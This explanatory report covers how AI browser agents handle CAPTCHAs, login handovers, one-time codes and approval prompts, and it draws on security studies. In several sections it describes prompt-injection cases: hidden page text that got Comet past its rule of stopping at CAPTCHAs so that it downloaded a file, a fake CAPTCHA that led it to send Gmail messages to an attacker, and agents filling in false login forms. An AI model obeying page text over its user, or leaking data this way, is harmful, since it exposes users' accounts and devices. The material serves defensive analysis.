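The puzzles differ from those in Open CaptchaWorld, so the step from 40% to 90% is not a measured improvement. The conditions were also easy for the agents. Results got worse on cluttered pages, and worse still when the test accepted a correct answer only if the clicks and drags that led to it were consistent with real solving. However, developers have since released stronger models than any of these.

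Designers can make new puzzles. In *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (February 2026), humans solved 98.8% of a new set, while every agent tested did far worse. That advantage may not last, because specialized solvers adapt too. In *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era*, Salman and Bicakci (2026) combined a small open-weight model with an image detector and reached 85.4% accuracy on images from Google's reCAPTCHA v2. Their system improves with use, so after a few more encounters it may solve a puzzle that it fails today.

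They also collect older results, including an image-recognition program that solved reCAPTCHA v2 83.25% of the time. So purpose-built programs could solve common CAPTCHAs while general agents were still failing at them. The agents' inability never protected sites much, and developers now have little reason to expect it to make an agent pause. An agent that stops at a CAPTCHA in late 2026 most likely does so because someone decided it should.

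### Checks with nothing to see

Many checks show the visitor nothing, which is a growing problem for this trigger. reCAPTCHA v3 gives each session a score between 0 and 1, based on signals such as the browser's state and the visitor's behavior. The site then decides how to respond to a low score (the default threshold is 0.5), for example by blocking the visitor or asking for further proof.

Ousat and colleagues looked for four CAPTCHA services on 350,174 landing pages of popular sites and found at least one on 35,786. They also tested each CAPTCHA-solving service 100 times on each type of CAPTCHA it offered to solve.

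| Check | What the visitor meets | Share of sites found | Services offering to solve it | Their success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA v3 | Nothing | 67% | 7 of 7 | 0–63% |
| reCAPTCHA v2 | A tick box or nothing, then sometimes an image grid | 25% | 7 of 7 | 100% |
| Cloudflare Turnstile | A tick box or nothing | 5% | 6 of 7 | 100% |
| hCaptcha | An image puzzle | 3% | 2 of 7 | 100% on easy puzzles, 58–100% on hard ones |

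The count did not cover login or checkout pages, where sites often put these checks, so the true numbers are higher. Google has since made reCAPTCHA v2 and v3 part of Google Cloud Fraud Defense, which works the same way for this purpose.

The services did worst against reCAPTCHA v3, at 23% on average, because it scores the session itself and leaves no puzzle to send elsewhere. An agent, however, works inside the session. Ousat and colleagues found that reCAPTCHA v3 accepted or rejected an agent mainly based on the browser and account it used. Switching among four language models did not change whether reCAPTCHA v3 accepted the agent, but it did affect whether the agent finished the login.

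Even an agent that always stops at CAPTCHAs would not stop at these hidden checks, because it would not see them. It would either reach the protected page or be turned away, without any human involvement. The rule applies only to checks that a model can see, which a minority of sites use, according to these figures.

### PromptFix

In August 2025 Guardio published a test called PromptFix that closely resembles the clinic errand. A scammer poses as the victim's doctor's office and sends a link to recent blood test results. The victim asks an AI assistant, in this case Comet, to handle it. Comet follows the link and arrives at a CAPTCHA.

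A person looking at the page would see an ordinary CAPTCHA tick box. According to Guardio, Comet was programmed to stop there and ask the user to solve it. But Guardio had also put hidden text on the page that the agent could read. The text presented the CAPTCHA as a special kind for AI, which the agent could complete for the user by clicking a button. Comet clicked the button, and a file downloaded.

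Guardio had made the file harmless, but a real attacker could have put malware on the user's own computer. Guardio adds that the same approach could lead an agent to email personal details or share files from the user's cloud storage, though it doesn't describe testing either.

Like the fake shop, this is a vendor's demonstration with no success rate, so it shows that the attack can work but not how often. The demonstration focused on Comet, but Guardio told The Hacker News (2025) that the attack also worked on ChatGPT's agent mode, where the file landed in a virtual environment instead of on the user's computer.

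Neither The Hacker News nor Infosecurity Magazine's *“PromptFix” Attacks Could Supercharge Agentic AI Threats* included a response from Perplexity, and nobody seems to have published a retest of the same scenario on later browsers. Claude Opus 5's strong results in other browser tests suggest that current agents would do better, but they don't show how any particular browser would handle this page.

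An earlier audit makes the finding more credible. Trail of Bits, a security firm hired by Perplexity, tested Comet in April 2025, before its launch. The firm's *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) reports that Comet's assistant was more likely to obey instructions that appeared to be part of a security measure, such as a CAPTCHA. In one demonstration, a user asked for a summary of a web page, and a fake CAPTCHA on the page led the assistant to send the user's Gmail messages to the attacker.

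Perplexity's head of security said the audit had helped the company identify and close these gaps before launch. Guardio tested the released browser with a different attack. Perplexity may therefore have fixed what the auditors found, and Comet may still have trusted a fake check that the auditors had not tried.

### Who explains the cue

To follow the rule "stop at a CAPTCHA", an agent has to notice the CAPTCHA and judge that the rule covers it. Both steps depend on the page, so an attacker can influence the judgement without persuading the agent that it may solve CAPTCHAs in general. In PromptFix, Guardio only had to give Comet a reason to treat one CAPTCHA as an exception.

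That makes the attack harder to catch than an injected instruction that plainly contradicts the user. The victim wanted the test results, the check blocked access to them, and completing it looked helpful. Anthropic uses a classifier to verify that each action its browser agent takes is safe and matches the user's request. Here, getting past the check and downloading a file would both match the request, because the user asked for a document. The classifier would have to recognize that the click was unsafe, and much of its evidence would come from the page that presented the check.

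The attacker's explanation had some basis, because some sites do have separate checks for agents. These checks use signed messages between the agent's software and the site, so they don't need on-page instructions for a model to click something. A model with only vague information about how these checks work could be easier to fool than one with no information about them.

People fall for fake checks as well. PromptFix takes its name from ClickFix, a scam in which a fake error or verification message gets a person to copy a malicious script and run it. A ClickFix victim has to perform several odd steps, any of which might arouse suspicion, while Comet had to click only once.

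If Comet had paused, it would have sent the user to a page that a scammer controlled and asked them to complete the check there. The user would probably have trusted that request more than the original email. Pausing at a suspicious CAPTCHA protects the user only if they learn something that helps them judge it, such as the site's address and the fact that the agent got there from a link in a stranger's message.

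### Stopping whatever the page says

The most direct remedy is for the agent to decide whether to stop based on the type of element, ignoring any explanation on the page. Google's sample instructions come close to this, covering CAPTCHAs "of any kind" and every other test of whether a visitor is human, with no exception for sites that seem to invite agents. An agent that followed them literally would have stopped at Guardio's page.

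The model still has to recognize the element, though, and an attacker can try to influence that too. A developer might prefer to have the harness detect CAPTCHAs. Ordinary software can do this without interpreting any text, because the big CAPTCHA services leave recognizable code in a page, which Ousat and colleagues used to count CAPTCHAs. But a fake check need not contain that code, so the harness would reliably stop the agent at genuine CAPTCHAs and miss the fake ones, which are more dangerous to the user.

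A one-sided rule would cover both. The agent could take anything on a page as a reason to pause, but never as a reason not to. Guardio's text called the button a kind of CAPTCHA, which would have been enough to trigger the pause under this rule, whatever else the text claimed. Honest sites would lose little, since their arrangements for agents do not depend on such text. The drawback is that anyone who controls a page could stop the agent at will.

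Developers can also limit what the model reads. PromptFix relied on text that was in the page but invisible on the screen. An agent that works only from screenshots, as in Google's basic design, gets roughly what a person would see, so it would have missed that text. An attacker could make the same claim visible, but a user who happened to be watching might then find it odd that a clinic's page was addressing an AI.

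The same difference limits Google's optional injection detector, which examines screenshots. If a developer also gives the model the page's underlying text, the detector will not examine everything the model receives.

### Holding the download

A second trigger can catch what the first one misses. Under Google's sample instructions, an agent that wrongly accepted the fake check would still have to ask before saving the file.

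If this rule is a written instruction, it works only when the model can identify a click that will start a download, and Comet had reason to treat its click as completing a check. A harness can hold the file when it arrives, regardless of the button's label.

The user then has to make a good decision, which is close to as hard as it gets on this errand because they are expecting a file. Most people would say yes if asked whether to save their blood test results. A useful request would include the file's type and source. Test results usually arrive as a document, so a program from an unfamiliar address should look suspicious, at least to a user who knows the difference.

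Running the browser in a sandbox also helps. In Guardio's test of ChatGPT's agent mode, the agent made the same mistake, but the sandbox kept the file off the user's computer. Neither a sandbox nor a hold on downloads would stop a deceived agent from sending an email or changing who can read a shared folder. Those actions need their own holds, and each one adds interruptions.

### Letting agents identify themselves

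Sites use CAPTCHAs because they cannot tell who is visiting. If an agent could prove which agent it was, a site could openly admit, limit or refuse it. One way to do this is Web Bot Auth, in which the agent's browser adds a cryptographic signature to its traffic and participating sites check the signature. Browserbase offers Web Bot Auth to its customers. Zhen and Hamilton say that Google is connecting reCAPTCHA to several such systems and building controls that let sites challenge or block agents based on their identity and behavior.

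Zhen and Hamilton also warn that a trusted identity is not enough, because someone may have taken over the agent. PromptFix is an example, since a valid signature from Comet would have made no difference. A signature lets a site recognize the agent but doesn't help the agent judge whether the site is honest, and a scammer's page has no reason to check signatures.

Identification could still help the user indirectly. If genuine sites showed fewer CAPTCHAs to agents that identified themselves, a strict rule to stop at every CAPTCHA would interrupt users less often. Users would also have more reason to be suspicious at each pause, because a larger share of the remaining CAPTCHAs would be fake. As a hypothetical example, suppose one in 1,000 of the CAPTCHAs an agent meets is fake. If genuine sites dropped nine-tenths of theirs, about one in 100 of the rest would be fake.

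For signatures to be widely adopted, sites would have to give agents that identify themselves reasonable access. An identified agent is easier for a site to turn away, while one that passes for a human may get in. Browserbase offers signatures, CAPTCHA solving and proxies, which route traffic through other addresses, on the same page of its documentation. A developer whose signed agents get blocked can switch to the other tools.

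Ousat and colleagues suggest research into a related idea, where a user gives an identified agent a secret that shows a site whom the agent works for. This would help sites deal with the reseller in Zhen and Hamilton's example, because they could see that the 10,000 agents belong to one person instead of mistaking them for 10,000 customers.

### Proving that a person is there

Some sites will still want a human. Google's newer challenge asks the user to scan a QR code with their phone, which then attests that a unique person is present. Zhen and Hamilton argue that software cannot cheaply imitate a particular human with a particular piece of hardware, so the challenge should make automated abuse too expensive at scale. Ousat and colleagues recommend a similar approach based on their own results. They conclude that a solved CAPTCHA is weak evidence of a human, and that sites should tie trust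 to something an attacker cannot easily move between machines, such as a device.

An agent in a cloud browser has no phone to scan with, so it must call the user, however capable it is and whatever it has come to believe about the check. The site gets the handover a CAPTCHA was meant to produce, without relying on the agent's developer to enforce a rule.

Requiring the user to scan a code with a phone still has drawbacks. An agent that works while its user is asleep will have to wait until morning. CAPTCHA-solving services could presumably pay workers to scan codes, although the need for separate devices should raise the price well above a fraction of a cent. A scan also confirms only that someone is present, not that they know what the agent will do next.

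The phone challenge also does not protect anyone from a page like Guardio's, because a scammer can leave it out or imitate it. Users who get used to scanning codes to prove they are human may scan a fake one just as readily. The attacker's page would then open on the phone, where a checker in the agent's browser could not examine it.

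## Login pages and the handover of control

After the CAPTCHA, the agent on the clinic errand reaches a login form. The pause here mainly benefits the user, who has good reason to keep the password from the agent. SiliconANGLE's *1Password brings secure credential access to Anthropic’s Claude* (2026) describes the two poor choices users had until recently: paste the password into the conversation, where the model would read it, or stop and sign in by hand at every step. A handover builds the manual sign-in into the product.

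### From login form to signed-in agent

OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) announced a login handover for ChatGPT Work on August 25. Going by the description in Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in*, the clinic errand would proceed like this:

1. The agent opens the clinic's page, finds a login form and stops.
2. A separate review model checks where the password would go and whether the page looks like phishing, meaning a false page that exists to steal logins.
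3. The user receives a sign-in form and can inspect the site's address and a preview before typing anything.
4. The user enters the username and password, plus a security code if the site wants one. These go straight to the remote browser. The model never receives them, and OpenAI does not store them.
5. The site accepts the login and gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that marks it as signed in. The agent resumes its work.

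Operator's takeover mode was a simpler version of this. OpenAI promised not to record what the user typed. This was probably easier to ensure than having the model stop at logins, because the harness takes the screenshots and can stop taking them, whereas the model first had to recognise a login page.

A handover can also fail. When MacStories tried the August version in Safari on a Mac, some sites blocked the login. On others, the agent asked the reviewer to take over, but the interface froze or the login panel never appeared. Logging in worked better on an iPhone, although one site required several rounds of CAPTCHA. These faults matter for security because a frustrated user may type the password into the chat instead. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* tells users never to do that.

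### What the handover hides

A model can later reveal anything it has read, including on a page that an attacker controls. Horne (2026) reported in *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* that the security firm LayerX tested six AI browsing tools in June 2026 and got all of them to leak sensitive data. Most of the vendors had not yet fixed the problem. The main benefit of a handover is that the model never receives the password, so an attacker can't trick the model into leaking it.

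Notebookcheck points out that the session cookie is enough to enter the account without the password or security code, and that it stays on a computer at OpenAI after the user has closed their own. The agent can also act inside the account for as long as the session lasts. ChatGPT Work prompts the user again before consequential actions such as payments, but it might not do so when a hostile page misleads the agent into reading something private.

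A handover does not make the page genuine. The sign-in form protects the password on its way to the site, but if an attacker runs the site, the attacker receives the password. ChatGPT Work's review model is meant to catch this, but someone still has to notice that the page is fake after the agent has failed to.

### LoginTrap: the agent never stops

An agent that holds the user's details may fill in a false login form without asking a person for help. *LoginTrap* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) measures how often this happens. The attacker in the study runs copies of ordinary web pages, adds a false login prompt, and controls the login page it leads to. The attacker does not know what the user has asked for, which model the agent uses or what safety rules it follows, and cannot alter the agent or observe its reasoning. An attack that works under these limits does not need to be tailored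 to one victim, so it can target every agent that visits.

The researchers copied 80 pages from travel, shopping, entertainment, information and service sites, and gave agents 1,175 ordinary tasks on them, such as finding or comparing information. Across four models, the open-source agent Browser-Use clicked through to the false login 93% of the time on average and entered sensitive information, invented for the test, 86% of the time. The researchers then compared three agent designs, all using GPT-4o. The attack's average success rate was 79%, with a range from 68% to 89%.

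Judging by the logs, the gap between 93% and 86% seems to come from agents that left the form incomplete, ended the task early or returned to what they had been doing, rather than from agents that became suspicious at the form. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 most consistently went from the prompt to a completed form, and Guo and colleagues conclude that being good at finishing tasks can make the attack work better. They suspect something similar of Skyvern, which has a separate component that validates its progress and may help it complete the false form once it has accepted the login as part of the task.

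With Browser-Use, every one of the 80 pages produced at least one successful attack against each of the four models. This sounds worse than it is, because each page had up to nine attempts. If each attempt had an independent 40% chance of success, nine attempts would produce at least one success about 99% of the time, so the averages are more informative.

The team also tried defences in the user's instructions, the agent's standing instructions, and a layer that supervises the agent's actions. These reduced the leaks but didn't eliminate them. The team recommends that future defences consider whether the user's task needs a login, as well as whether the page looks suspicious. This is promising because it doesn't depend on spotting a forgery. Comparing hotel prices doesn't require signing in, so a login request would be suspect even on a perfect copy of a hotel's site. The check would help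 less with the clinic errand, where the user expects a login.

The 86% needs two qualifications. None of the four models is current, and GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may well do better. More importantly, the agents held the user's details as background information from the start. A handover design would withhold the password, and the agent would have had nothing to type into that field. The experiment therefore measures how readily an agent gives away what it has, and it is a poor estimate of how often products with a handover leak passwords. (An agent with a handover may still know the user's name, address and date of birth, which a false form can request too.)

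A handover would not have stopped the first part of the attack, though. Suppose an agent followed the false prompts just as often and then, as designed, asked the user to sign in instead of entering the password itself. The user would face an attacker's login page in 93% of the tasks. If half of users typed their password, the attacker would obtain it in about 47% of the tasks.

### Guardio's bank email: the person is deceived

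Guardio had set up that situation a year earlier, in the same series of tests as its fake CAPTCHA. Its researchers sent an email from a new ProtonMail address, posing as an investment manager at Wells Fargo. The email linked to a real phishing page that had been online for several days and that Google Safe Browsing had not flagged. Comet, which was handling the user's inbox, marked the email as a to-do item from the bank and opened the link without checking it. When the fake login page loaded, Comet asked the user to enter their credentials and helped with the form.

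Comet stopped where it should have, but the user had lost most of the evidence people use to spot phishing. Someone who opens such an email themselves can see that a bank manager is writing from a ProtonMail address, hover over the link to see where it leads, and notice that the message was unexpected. Comet's user saw none of this. Comet had turned the email's claim to come from Wells Fargo into a to-do item, without showing who had made the claim. The login page then appeared during a task the user had started, on the recommendation of a tool they trusted. Guardio describes this as the browser vouching for the page.

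Guardio tested only the browser, so its test doesn't measure how many users would have been deceived. Some would have looked at the address bar and stopped. But the argument about missing evidence doesn't depend on that number, and it applies to any agent that reads messages and follows links out of the user's sight, however good its model is.

### Showing the address and the route

The obvious fix is to let users see the evidence again. ChatGPT Work's form lets the user inspect the address, which would have been the best clue in the Wells Fargo case. By default, the product also asks before it uses any new site, so the user has an earlier chance to object to an odd name. Users can instead choose automatic approval after a check, or allow everything, which OpenAI advises against.

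A displayed address helps the user only if it comes from the harness. *Fake AI Marketing Sites Put a Browser Inside Your Browser* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes phishing sites that imitated ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Muse to steal logins for advertising accounts. As the title suggests, the sites displayed a fake browser window inside the page, and such a window can show any address the attacker chooses. Users who take over a remote browser are especially exposed because they are already looking at a picture of a browser inside another window. The agent's product should therefore display the true address in its own interface, outside the area where the page can draw.

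Even a true address is hard for people to judge. They often overlook such details in approval requests, and few customers know all the domains that many companies use. It is easier to judge how the agent reached the page. A request could show that the agent followed a link in an email, that the sender used a ProtonMail address, and that the user had never heard from that sender before. The harness can record all of this without relying on the model's account. Notebookcheck mentions an address and a preview in OpenAI's form, but no history of this kind.

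A list of sensitive sites gives limited protection against phishing. According to 9to5Google, Chrome's agent uses a fixed list to decide when to ask the user before opening certain banking or medical sites. This is a sound way to protect a real bank account from a misled agent. But a phishing page at a new address would not be on the list, so an agent that pauses at the real Wells Fargo site could open a copy without asking. A developer can partly fix this by reversing the rule, so that the agent treats any login page at an unfamiliar address as sensitive.

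### Passwords that work on one site only

A password manager, a program that stores logins and fills them in, can take the judgement away from both the agent and the user. 1Password for Claude launched on July 16, 2026, according to SiliconANGLE. 1Password says that Claude asks for a login and may give a reason. The 1Password app on the user's Mac then shows the matching logins, and the user approves one, picks another or refuses. According to 1Password, the app treats everything in Claude's request as unverified, uses it only to find logins and shows it as plain text, so a request influenced by a hostile page can't release anything by itself.

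During the pause, the user now only has to confirm the login. Claude then stops reading the page while 1Password fills in the username and password, submits the form and checks that the submission went through. If it fails, 1Password clears the fields before Claude resumes reading the page. Claude learns the name of the login, the username and the saved site, but not the password.

1Password fills in a login only on a page that matches the website saved with it, a rule that password managers had long before agents. A Wells Fargo login would not match Guardio's phishing page, so 1Password would not have filled in the password even if the agent and the user had both believed the page was real. The rule would still have applied if the user had searched for the login and selected it by hand.

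Users can override a password manager's address check, and 1Password's help pages explain how. If the right login does not appear, the pages advise users to compare the saved address with that of the sign-in page and to update the saved one if they differ. Users need this option because legitimate sites do move their login pages. On a fake page, however, the same advice would lead them to save the attacker's address and disable the check that was protecting them. The prompt could instead warn users about the mismatch and name the site they normally sign in to. Users can also bypass the check by copying the password from the manager and pasting it into the page, and the check can't help on sites where they have no saved login.

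Chrome takes a similar approach with Google's own password manager. 9to5Google reports that the browser asks the user before signing in and that the model has no direct access to stored passwords.

Passkeys go further because they leave no password to copy. A passkey is a cryptographic credential stored on the user's device or a security key. OpenAI explains that the user unlocks it with a face, a fingerprint, a PIN or a touch of the key. The device then answers a challenge from the site. The browser will use a passkey only with the site it was created for, so a copy of the bank's page at another address gets nothing that works on the real site. The user also has no saved address to edit.

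Passkeys currently work poorly with agents. 1Password for Claude does not support passkeys. Cloud browsers have another problem, because the browser runs in a data centre while the passkey is on the user's phone or laptop. The standard way to use a phone's passkey on another computer checks that the two devices are close together. An agent that works in a browser on the user's own machine avoids this problem, as long as the user is there to unlock the passkey.

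Sites that accept passkeys usually accept passwords as well, so attackers can still phish for the password. OpenAI offers users a stricter mode called Advanced Account Security. The company says this mode shortens sessions and disables passwords, sign-in codes by email or text message, and account recovery by email. Users also have to look after recovery keys in case they lose their other means of signing in. The extra trouble is reasonable for an account that an agent can use to reach many others, but probably too much for a restaurant booking site.

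### Starting the agent logged out

All of these safeguards depend on the agent reaching a login form. An agent in the user's everyday browser often doesn't reach one, because the user is already signed in to their email, their bank and the clinic. It gets into those accounts without pausing and without anyone deciding that it should.

OpenAI's products offer both arrangements. The browser built into the ChatGPT desktop app keeps its own cookies and logins, and ChatGPT waits while the user signs in there. The cloud browser is also separate from the user's own sessions. The company's Chrome extension works in the user's existing profile, with its open tabs and signed-in sessions, and OpenAI advises users to check which account is active before letting ChatGPT continue.

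Starting an agent logged out limits what an attacker can gain by misleading it. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) lists user reviews among the places where a prompt injection can appear. If an agent comparing kettles reads an injection in a review, the attacker could gain much more if the same browser is also signed in to the user's email.

Starting logged out means more logins, and a fake login, like a fake CAPTCHA, is harder to notice among many genuine ones. Persistent sessions reduce the number of login requests but bring back the risk that starting logged out was meant to remove. MacStories' reviewer signed in to two sites on an iPhone, then used the agent from a Mac and found it still signed in.

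A sensible compromise is to decide by site. The agent could stay signed in to an analytics dashboard, where a misled agent can do little harm, but be signed out of the bank or clinic site at the end of each task. ChatGPT Work users can sign the agent out of a single site by deleting that site's browser data in the settings. Few people are likely to remember to do this after every task, so it would be better for the product to offer it as a default.

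1Password discards the approved logins when the agent finishes its task, when the browser closes, or after nine hours, whichever comes first. But a session the agent has already opened can continue after that, and 1Password says the agent's own safeguards govern what happens in it.

### One-time codes and proof that a person is present

Many sites ask for a one-time code in addition to the password, and some ask for one before a sensitive change to an account. The code usually arrives by email or text message, or comes from an app. Sites treat it as evidence that a person is present because they assume only the account's owner can read it. That assumption fails for emailed codes when the owner has given an agent access to the inbox. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) found that prompt injection could get some agents with email access past approval steps that relied on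 emailed codes. A wallet provider now warns its customers against giving agents access to their email.

The simplest precaution is to receive codes somewhere the agent cannot read, such as an authenticator app on a phone it does not control. An inbox that an agent summarises every morning is a poor place for them. Breckenridge and colleagues propose a stronger precaution for consequential actions. They argue that a service can be sure of a person's approval only if it comes through a trusted device outside the agent's control. In their prototype, the user approves on a phone or a hardware wallet with a button press or a biometric check.

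Moving the codes does not protect users from fake login pages. The sites that Abdullahi describes collected both passwords and security codes in real time, while the codes were still valid. A user who completes a handover on such a page gives the attacker proof that the user is present, which the attacker can pass on to the real site.

The password manager 1Password can fill in one-time codes along with the password, so a correct code no longer shows that a person has just read it. The evidence of a person is now the user's approval in the 1Password app, which is not visible to the site. This is acceptable if the user looks at the prompt before approving it, and at least the agent can't approve it itself.

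For purchases, OpenAI has replaced typing with a biometric check. OpenAI's November release notes, *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), introduce ChatGPT Wallet, which lets dots pay with a saved card. Before a dot pays, the user reviews the merchant, items, total and card, then authorizes the purchase with Face ID or Touch ID. An agent with access to the user's inbox could find an emailed code there, but not a fingerprint. The user also approves a specific purchase, whereas a code alone might have authorized anything. The wallet gives the merchant a substitute for the card number, so a fake shop could still take a payment the user approved, but it would not get card details like those Comet once typed into Guardio's fake Walmart.

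## What people notice when an agent asks for approval

A fingerprint proves that the user was present when a payment went through, but not that they read the request. Approval protects the user only if the request contains enough information to expose a bad action and the user notices that information. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that four relied on the user's approval at least some of the time, often with frequent prompts.

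### What a request should show

Suppose an agent asks for permission to send an email. To judge the request, the user needs to know four things:

- the exact action, including the text and any attachment
- the target, in this case the recipient's address
- the consequence, such as who will be able to read what afterwards
- the origin of the idea, meaning whether it came from the user or from something the agent read

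Each of these can reveal a problem that the others miss. An email's address can be correct while its attachment contains something private. The whole email can look harmless even though the user never asked for one, and only its origin would show that.

Real approval requests often leave out the consequences of the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 user reports and, in 31 of them, blames approval prompts that showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a command to run a setup script looks routine, but a user who approves it authorizes whatever the script contains.

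### A button labelled "Save draft"

An approval request can mislead if it uses the agent's own summary or copies the label of the button the agent is about to press, which are the easiest ways to word it. An agent that has mistaken a page's instructions for its user's will probably repeat the mistake in its summary, and whoever runs the page chooses the button's label. Attackers can also manipulate the text of the request, a technique that security researchers call "Lies-in-the-Loop".

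*The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to save a bank transfer as a draft. The page's only button is labelled "Save draft", but pressing it sends 5,000 to an attacker's account. An approval request based on the label would describe the action as saving the draft, which is what the user wanted, so even a careful user would approve it and lose the money.

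The card that Irshad and colleagues propose takes its details from the form the browser is about to submit. For the same click, it shows a transfer of 5,000 to mule@evil.com, labels these details as coming from the page, displays a warning, and makes "Deny" the most prominent button. The card appears in the browser's own interface, where the page cannot alter or cover it.

The process has five steps:

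1. The software labels everything the model reads as coming from either the user or the page.
2. Before an action that may be hard to undo, it reads the destination site, recipient, amount and any file from the form itself.
3. It compares these details with the user's instruction. It raises the risk level if the instruction does not mention an outside recipient or the amount, or if the user only wanted information and the agent is about to submit something.
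4. It shows the card and waits. Low-risk actions need only a single tap.
5. As the browser sends the form, the software checks the recipient and amount again, and cancels the action if they differ from what the user approved.

The last check is necessary because a page can change between the approval and the submission.

Like OpenAI's check for leaks from ChatGPT conversations, the card shows the user the real data instead of a description of it.

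Irshad and colleagues tested the card on 13 attacks and 11 legitimate tasks, using pages they had built. They ran two language models on the full set three times and three others on part of it once. Without an approval step, 78% of the attacks succeeded. A prompt based on the button's label reduced this only to 72%, while the card reduced it to 0%. The agents completed between 77% and 80% of the legitimate tasks in all three conditions.

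The study used a simple rule in place of real users. With the label-based prompt, the rule denied a request only if the label named an alarming action that was not part of the task. With the card, it denied every request that the software had marked as high risk. The 0% therefore shows that the software caught every attack the agents attempted, but not that a person would have acted on the warning. The 72% is easier to apply to real users, because a person who sees only a label that matches their own request has no reason to refuse.

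The card also blocked no legitimate tasks, but this was an easy test because each task either had no outside recipient or used one that the user's instruction supplied. People usually write "email Sarah" without giving an address. The card treats a recipient as the user's choice only if the address or its domain appears in the instruction, so an email to the real Sarah would apparently trigger the same warning as one to an attacker. Checking the user's address book might solve this, provided the agent could not edit it.

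### Accurate requests that people approve anyway

*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) uses data from a browser game in which players approved or denied a coding agent's commands. Some commands were routine, and others were signs that an attacker had taken over. The data cover more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions, and players' mean accuracy was 66.3%. Wauters equates this with missing one threat in three, although accuracy would normally also count blocked safe commands as errors.

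Players missed some types of threat more often than others. They missed 11.7% of plainly destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the computer. They missed 23.8% of commands that made lasting changes to the system, 33.4% of those that sent data out or ran untrusted code, and 35.0% of those that opened files outside the task, such as stored cloud passwords. Players can see that a destructive command is dangerous by reading it, but to recognize the other types they have to know what a file contains or who runs a web address.

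Players did worst when a command only named a script and the dangerous part was in the script itself. They missed 52.5% of these threats, compared with 28.4% of similar threats without a script. The game had displayed the script's contents in a log just above the request, but many players evidently did not read or did not understand them. A request should therefore include the part that matters instead of leaving it nearby for the user to find.

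One command would read a settings file in which some programmers store passwords. Players approved it 45.9% of the time. Either approving or denying it can be right, depending on whether the user's own file contains passwords, and players could not tell that from the command or the agent's log.

Players also blocked many harmless commands. They refused 45% of requests to delete the output of an earlier build, which programmers do routinely, and 59% of requests to use a company's internal source for software packages. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Another 7% approved every command.

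The game differs from real work in ways that affect the results in opposite directions. Players were under time pressure, which probably led to more mistakes. But they also knew they were being tested, and about 34% of the commands they saw were threats, so they had reason to be suspicious. At work, threats are rare, and a programmer who has approved hundreds of harmless commands expects the next one to be harmless too. The players also chose to take part, many probably after a discussion on Hacker News, a site popular with programmers. These differences make the overall miss rate less reliable than the comparison between types of threat.

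Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied people outside the software industry and used everyday actions instead of commands. In one group, 34 people approved or denied each of the 18 actions that an agent proposed during a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task. Each request accurately described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. They still approved 40.3% of the requests that went beyond the task (96 of 238).

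Their approval depended on the action. Thirty of the 34 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, 12 let it read private messages, and seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes, since a user might want the agent to call the airport. The simulation also involved no attacker and no real accounts, so participants had nothing to lose. But an attacker could exploit the same willingness by making a harmful action sound like a helpful extra. People might have been more careful if the request had said that the user hadn't asked for the action, but Yan did not test this.

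### When the agent has already been deceived

Wauters's players and Yan's participants knew that their job was to judge requests, but most people who use an agent are trying to get something else done. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) recreated that situation with 303 people, most of them well educated and frequent users of AI. The researchers gave them realistic tasks, such as choosing the best candidate for a position, and an agent to help. The researchers did not tell them that the study was about security or that an attack would corrupt the agent's work.

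The study had nine tasks, of which each participant did three in a session of about 40 minutes.

| What the attack corrupted | Tasks | Examples of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Material the agent read | Writing cover letters, ranking job candidates, preparing a medical report, assessing code, searching the web | A weaker candidate moves up the ranking; a report overstates a patient's risk |
| The agent's memory or stored knowledge | Suggesting a software package, booking appointments and travel, answering email | The agent recommends a malicious package; health details end up in a flight booking |
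| A tool the agent used | Comparing transport options | A competitor's fare appears higher than it is |

Li and colleagues assigned each participant one of three warnings: a notice at the start of the session, a reminder beside every response from the agent, or an alert when the agent produced something suspicious. The alert interrupted the work, and participants had to acknowledge it before continuing. After each task, participants said whether they had noticed anything unusual.

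With the opening notice, participants noticed something in 8.6% of cases. The reminder raised this to 20.0% and the alert to 25.0%. These figures are generous because they count "unsure" as noticing. With the notice, only 2.7% of participants correctly described what had gone wrong, compared with 17.2% with the alert. Even with the alert, which appeared because the output was suspicious, three quarters of participants reported nothing odd.

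The alert worked best when participants could check the agent's work quickly. It raised the share who noticed something from 6.3% to 40% in the cover letter task and from 9.8% to 50% in the web search task. In the transport and email tasks, where checking took more effort, the share rose only to 15%. An alert that tells people to be careful may achieve little unless it also gives them a quick way to check.

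Some participants found the warnings reassuring. Those who missed the attack often said that they trusted AI more after the session, especially if they had seen reminders or alerts. One credited the alerts with improving their "overall sense of safety". They seem to have taken the warnings as proof that the system was protecting them, though the warnings were meant to make them check for themselves.

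Technical expertise did not help. IT professionals noticed slightly less than other participants with every type of warning: 6.8% against 9.6% with the notice, 18.4% against 21.5% with the reminder, and 22.2% against 26.5% with the alert. In the task where the agent recommended a malicious software package, none of the professionals in the comparison noticed anything, while 8.1% of the others did. Li and colleagues suggest that experts focus on the quality of the agent's work and assume the information behind it is sound. The gaps are small and some groups had only a few dozen members, so the results are weak evidence that experts do worse, but better evidence that expertise offers little protection.

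Participants who trusted the agent less during a task noticed problems more often (23.2% against 7.0%). Li and colleagues see this as a sign that scepticism protects people. But participants rated their trust in the same questionnaire that asked whether they had noticed a problem, so noticing one may have lowered their trust. Ratings from before the session avoid this difficulty but gave mixed results.

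The paper also gives conflicting group sizes for the three warnings, with 101, 103 and 99 people in the text but 183, 60 and 60 in the tables. The ranking of the warnings is plausible and fits older research on security warnings, but the exact differences between them are less certain than they look.

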